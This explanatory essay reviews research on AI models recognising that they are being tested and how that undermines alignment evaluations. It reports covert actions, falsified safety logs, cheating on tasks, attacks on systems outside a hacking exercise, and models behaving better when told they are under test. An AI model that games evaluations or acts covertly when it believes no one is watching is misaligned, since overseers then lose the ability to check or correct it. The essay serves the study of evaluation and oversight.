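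The training also seems to have made the models better at noticing tests, or at least more inclined to mention them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that covers the study, Hobbhahn reports that some of the training at least doubled how often a model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, even though the researchers had removed the training examples that contained such reasoning.

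The researchers edited the models' reasoning to find out whether this awareness affected behaviour. Covert behaviour became more common when they deleted passages in which a model recognised a test, and less common when they inserted such passages. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Hobbhahn adds that the edits did not account for all of the behaviour, and that deleting the visible reasoning may leave some hidden awareness in place.

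Test recognition is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and that o3 never acted covertly when it did. For the rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests, whether or not it said so. That is possible, but a mix of real improvement and recognition seems more likely. The study cannot show how much each contributed. Unspoken recognition is more than a theoretical worry, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 often recognised tests and did not always say so.

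Ordinary training can produce the same awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no alignment tasks. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model was given.

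They then compared a late version from that stage with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also been through alignment training. In a test that gave the model a chance to falsify safety logs, falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, while metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write its metagaming down, because either would explain both falls.

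In another test, the model learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing some of its abilities. Misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%. This result looks worse than the first but is easier to interpret because the reasoning is still visible. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are using such cases to check other detection methods while models still write this reasoning down. That supports Hobbhahn's view that some detection work has to come early because it may not be possible later.

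### Tests that models recognise

By 2026, AI models were recognizing tests often enough to prevent some assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Developers now measure the problem in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how hard these measurements are to interpret. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

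| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system when stuck on a hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning at work | 64% | 19% |
| Triggered a serious misalignment flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Showed awareness of being tested in the same simulated work | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Falsified data in a test by Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

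OpenAI built the test of warnings after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned to pass that test. The improvement is therefore evidence that what Astra learned carries over to new situations, though Astra may have recognised those situations as tests.

The simulated coding work gives better evidence. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had each model continue them with simulated tools. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Awareness that Astra expressed in its reasoning therefore does not explain the difference, although unexpressed awareness still could. Neither model triggered a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be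 up to about 1 in 18,000, and this limit assumes that the AI that judged the transcripts never missed a case.

Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a setting that allowed more reasoning. Because of this, and because it had only three days to test Astra, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI interprets its own results more favourably but acknowledges the same problem.

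A model that recognises it is being tested can look worse than it is, as well as better. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

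A model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A willingness to misbehave in simulations can therefore matter even if the model would never knowingly do the same in reality.

Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognize a test, which can reveal cases the models don't mention. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 treating the situation as a test, and letting this affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness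 made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit's other results for the effect of awareness.

A direct way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, reports doing this on a task where Anthropic's models tended to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. It also doesn't show scheming, because Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint to follow the rules carefully. But a developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in place would have underestimated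 its cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

OpenAI calls alignment the primary lever for preventing misbehaviour, and treats monitoring as an additional layer that also shows where training needs to improve. Putting prevention first makes sense if monitoring is getting harder, as OpenAI's measurements suggest. But much of OpenAI's evidence that its training works comes from tests, so its confidence in prevention still depends on detection. Real use is a useful check because models seem to suspect a test much less often there. They showed this suspicion in 0.76% of the original coding conversations, compared with 9.6% when Astra continued them in simulation. However, any harm found in real use has already happened, so collecting this evidence does the least harm while models can do only limited damage.
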